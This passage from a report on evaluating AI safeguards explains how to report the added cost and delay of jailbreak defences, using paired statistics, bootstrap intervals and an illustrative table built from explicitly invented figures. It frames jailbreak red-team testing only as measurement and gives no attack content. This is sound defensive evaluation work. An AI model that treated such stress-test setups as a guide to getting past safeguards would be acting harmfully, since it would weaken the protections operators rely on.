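| Internal and external validity, reproducibility | Required by the EU Code, for its signatories |
| Standard errors or intervals for results | Recommended by the International Network |
| Reasoning setting, stated beside the results | Recommended by the International Network |
| Provider and known serving details | Recommended by the International Network |
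| Whether safeguards were on or off, and why | Recommended by the International Network |
| Token counts | Named by the International Network only as an example of data about a run |
| Latency, overhead against a baseline, dated prices | Absent from the International Network's recommendations |

An evaluator could follow all of the International Network's advice and still publish a test of a guarded model without stating how much the guard adds to cost or delay. This is partly because the guidance is mostly about measuring ability.

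CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. NIST has published a second draft on evaluation, which leaves the choice of measures to each organization. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing customized assessments. An operator could include cost and delay in such an assessment, but the announcement doesn't mention either.

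NIST has been cautious about combined scores. CoRIx, its instrument for measuring how well a system keeps working across real-world contexts, produces a tree that breaks a broad judgement down into narrower measurements. *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* described the planned output as "not a single real-valued score". In its report on the pilot, NIST listed the weighting of indicators and the treatment of uncertainty among the things still to explore or develop.

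### Uncertainty in the cost difference

Evaluators who report an interval for attack success often report cost without one, even though cost is also estimated from a sample. *AI Agents That Matter* gives error bars for both accuracy and cost, but they come from five runs on the same 164 problems, so they capture the randomness of the agents but not the variation from the choice of problems. A NIST publication from February 2026 offers statistical models for the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, but doesn't cover cost. It includes examples from 22 leading AI models, and NIST argues that its statistical models are often more precise than current techniques.

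As with delay, the simplest improvement is to run both configurations on the same requests and analyse the differences. If request $i$ costs $c_i$ without the safeguard and $c'_i$ with it, then

$$d_i = c'_i - c_i, \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. This works because most of the variation in cost comes from the requests. A question about a long contract is expensive under both configurations, and subtracting removes that shared part. If costs have the same standard deviation $s$ in both configurations and a correlation of $\rho$, then

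$$s_d = s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

Suppose requests use an average of 500 output-equivalent tokens, with a standard deviation of 400, and a safeguard adds 50. If the evaluator runs the same 400 requests with and without the safeguard, and the paired token counts have a correlation of 0.95, the 95% interval for the increase is 50 ± 12 tokens, or about 8% to 12%. If the evaluator used different requests for each configuration, the interval would be 50 ± 55, which includes zero. Getting the same precision without pairing would take 20 times as many requests per configuration.

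The correlation is lower when the model writes a fresh answer for each configuration, because two answers to the same question differ in length. If a check leaves the answer unchanged, as B's classifier does, the evaluator can generate the answer once and add up the cost of the extra calls, which removes the noise from differing lengths. A safeguard that changes the answer, such as an added instruction, needs fresh runs, ideally several per request. The evaluator should then average the runs for each request before calculating the interval, because runs of the same request are not independent observations.

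To show how a check affects an operator's bill, the evaluator should calculate the percentage overhead from total tokens rather than average the percentages for individual requests. Suppose a check adds 100 tokens to each of two requests, one of 100 tokens and one of 10,000. The separate overheads are 100% and 1%, which average 50.5%, but the operator's total rises from 10,100 tokens to 10,300, an increase of about 2%.

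Costs are often skewed by a few very large requests, which can make the usual formula give a poor interval. A bootstrap handles this better. The software draws $n$ requests at random from the sample, with replacement, recalculates the overhead, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure works for a median or a 95th percentile.

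Pairing also narrows the interval for the difference in attack success. In the invented example, suppose the evaluator sends the same 200 attacks to A and B, and 80 succeed against A and 44 against B. The width of the paired interval depends on how many attacks changed outcome. If 42 succeeded only against A and 6 only against B, the drop is 36 attacks, or 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 24. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would widen the interval to about 9 to 27.

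### A model results table

Here are the four configurations again, with invented figures for everything a reader would need:

| Configuration | Attack success (change from A) | Harmless requests refused | Prompt / generated tokens | Added cost | Added delay, median / 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2.0% | 1,000 / 500 | – | – |
| B | 22% (−24 to −12 points) | 2.6% | 2,000 / 501 | 2% (1.9% to 2.1%) | 0.1 s / 0.2 s |
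| C | 12% (−35 to −21 points) | 3.1% | 2,680 / 600 | 57% (55% to 59%) | 2.4 s / 3.1 s |
| D | 15% (−32 to −18 points) | 3.4% | 5,000 / 2,500 | 400% (395% to 405%) | 5.8 s / 14.0 s |

The figures mean little without a note like this one beside them:

- **Baseline.** A is a named version of the model with reasoning off. The provider's own filters were on for all four configurations. A's latency was 10.4 seconds at the median and 24 seconds at the 95th percentile.
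- **Traffic mix.** Cost, tokens and delay are for answered requests from a sample of 1,000 harmless ones in the operator's logs. Attack success comes from 200 jailbreak prompts, one attempt each. The operator estimates that one real request in 20,000 is an attack.
- **Calls counted.** The totals include the main model, B's classifier, C's self-check and all five of D's responses, which ran at the same time. They exclude the model that graded the attacks.
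- **Hardware.** All models ran on one provider's servers in a single region. The provider doesn't disclose its graphics cards, so the evaluator alternated between configurations over three days.
- **Prices.** On 1 October 2026, the main model cost $0.75 per million prompt tokens and $4.50 per million generated tokens. B's classifier cost $0.06 per million tokens of either kind. There was no caching discount.
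- **Uncertainty.** The ranges are 95% intervals from paired differences, over the 200 attacks for safety and the harmless requests for cost. Delays are also differences on the same request.

The note explains results that would look odd without it. B doubles the number of prompt tokens but adds only 2% to the cost, because the classifier is cheap per token. D's tail delay is long because the operator waits for the slowest of five responses.

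The attack success intervals for C and D overlap so much that this test can't show which is safer, but D adds seven times as much cost as C. The refusal rates are also uncertain, since an observed 2.0% in 1,000 requests is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 3%. An operator who chooses C over B stops another 10 attacks in every 100, for 55 points more cost and a little over two seconds of extra waiting.
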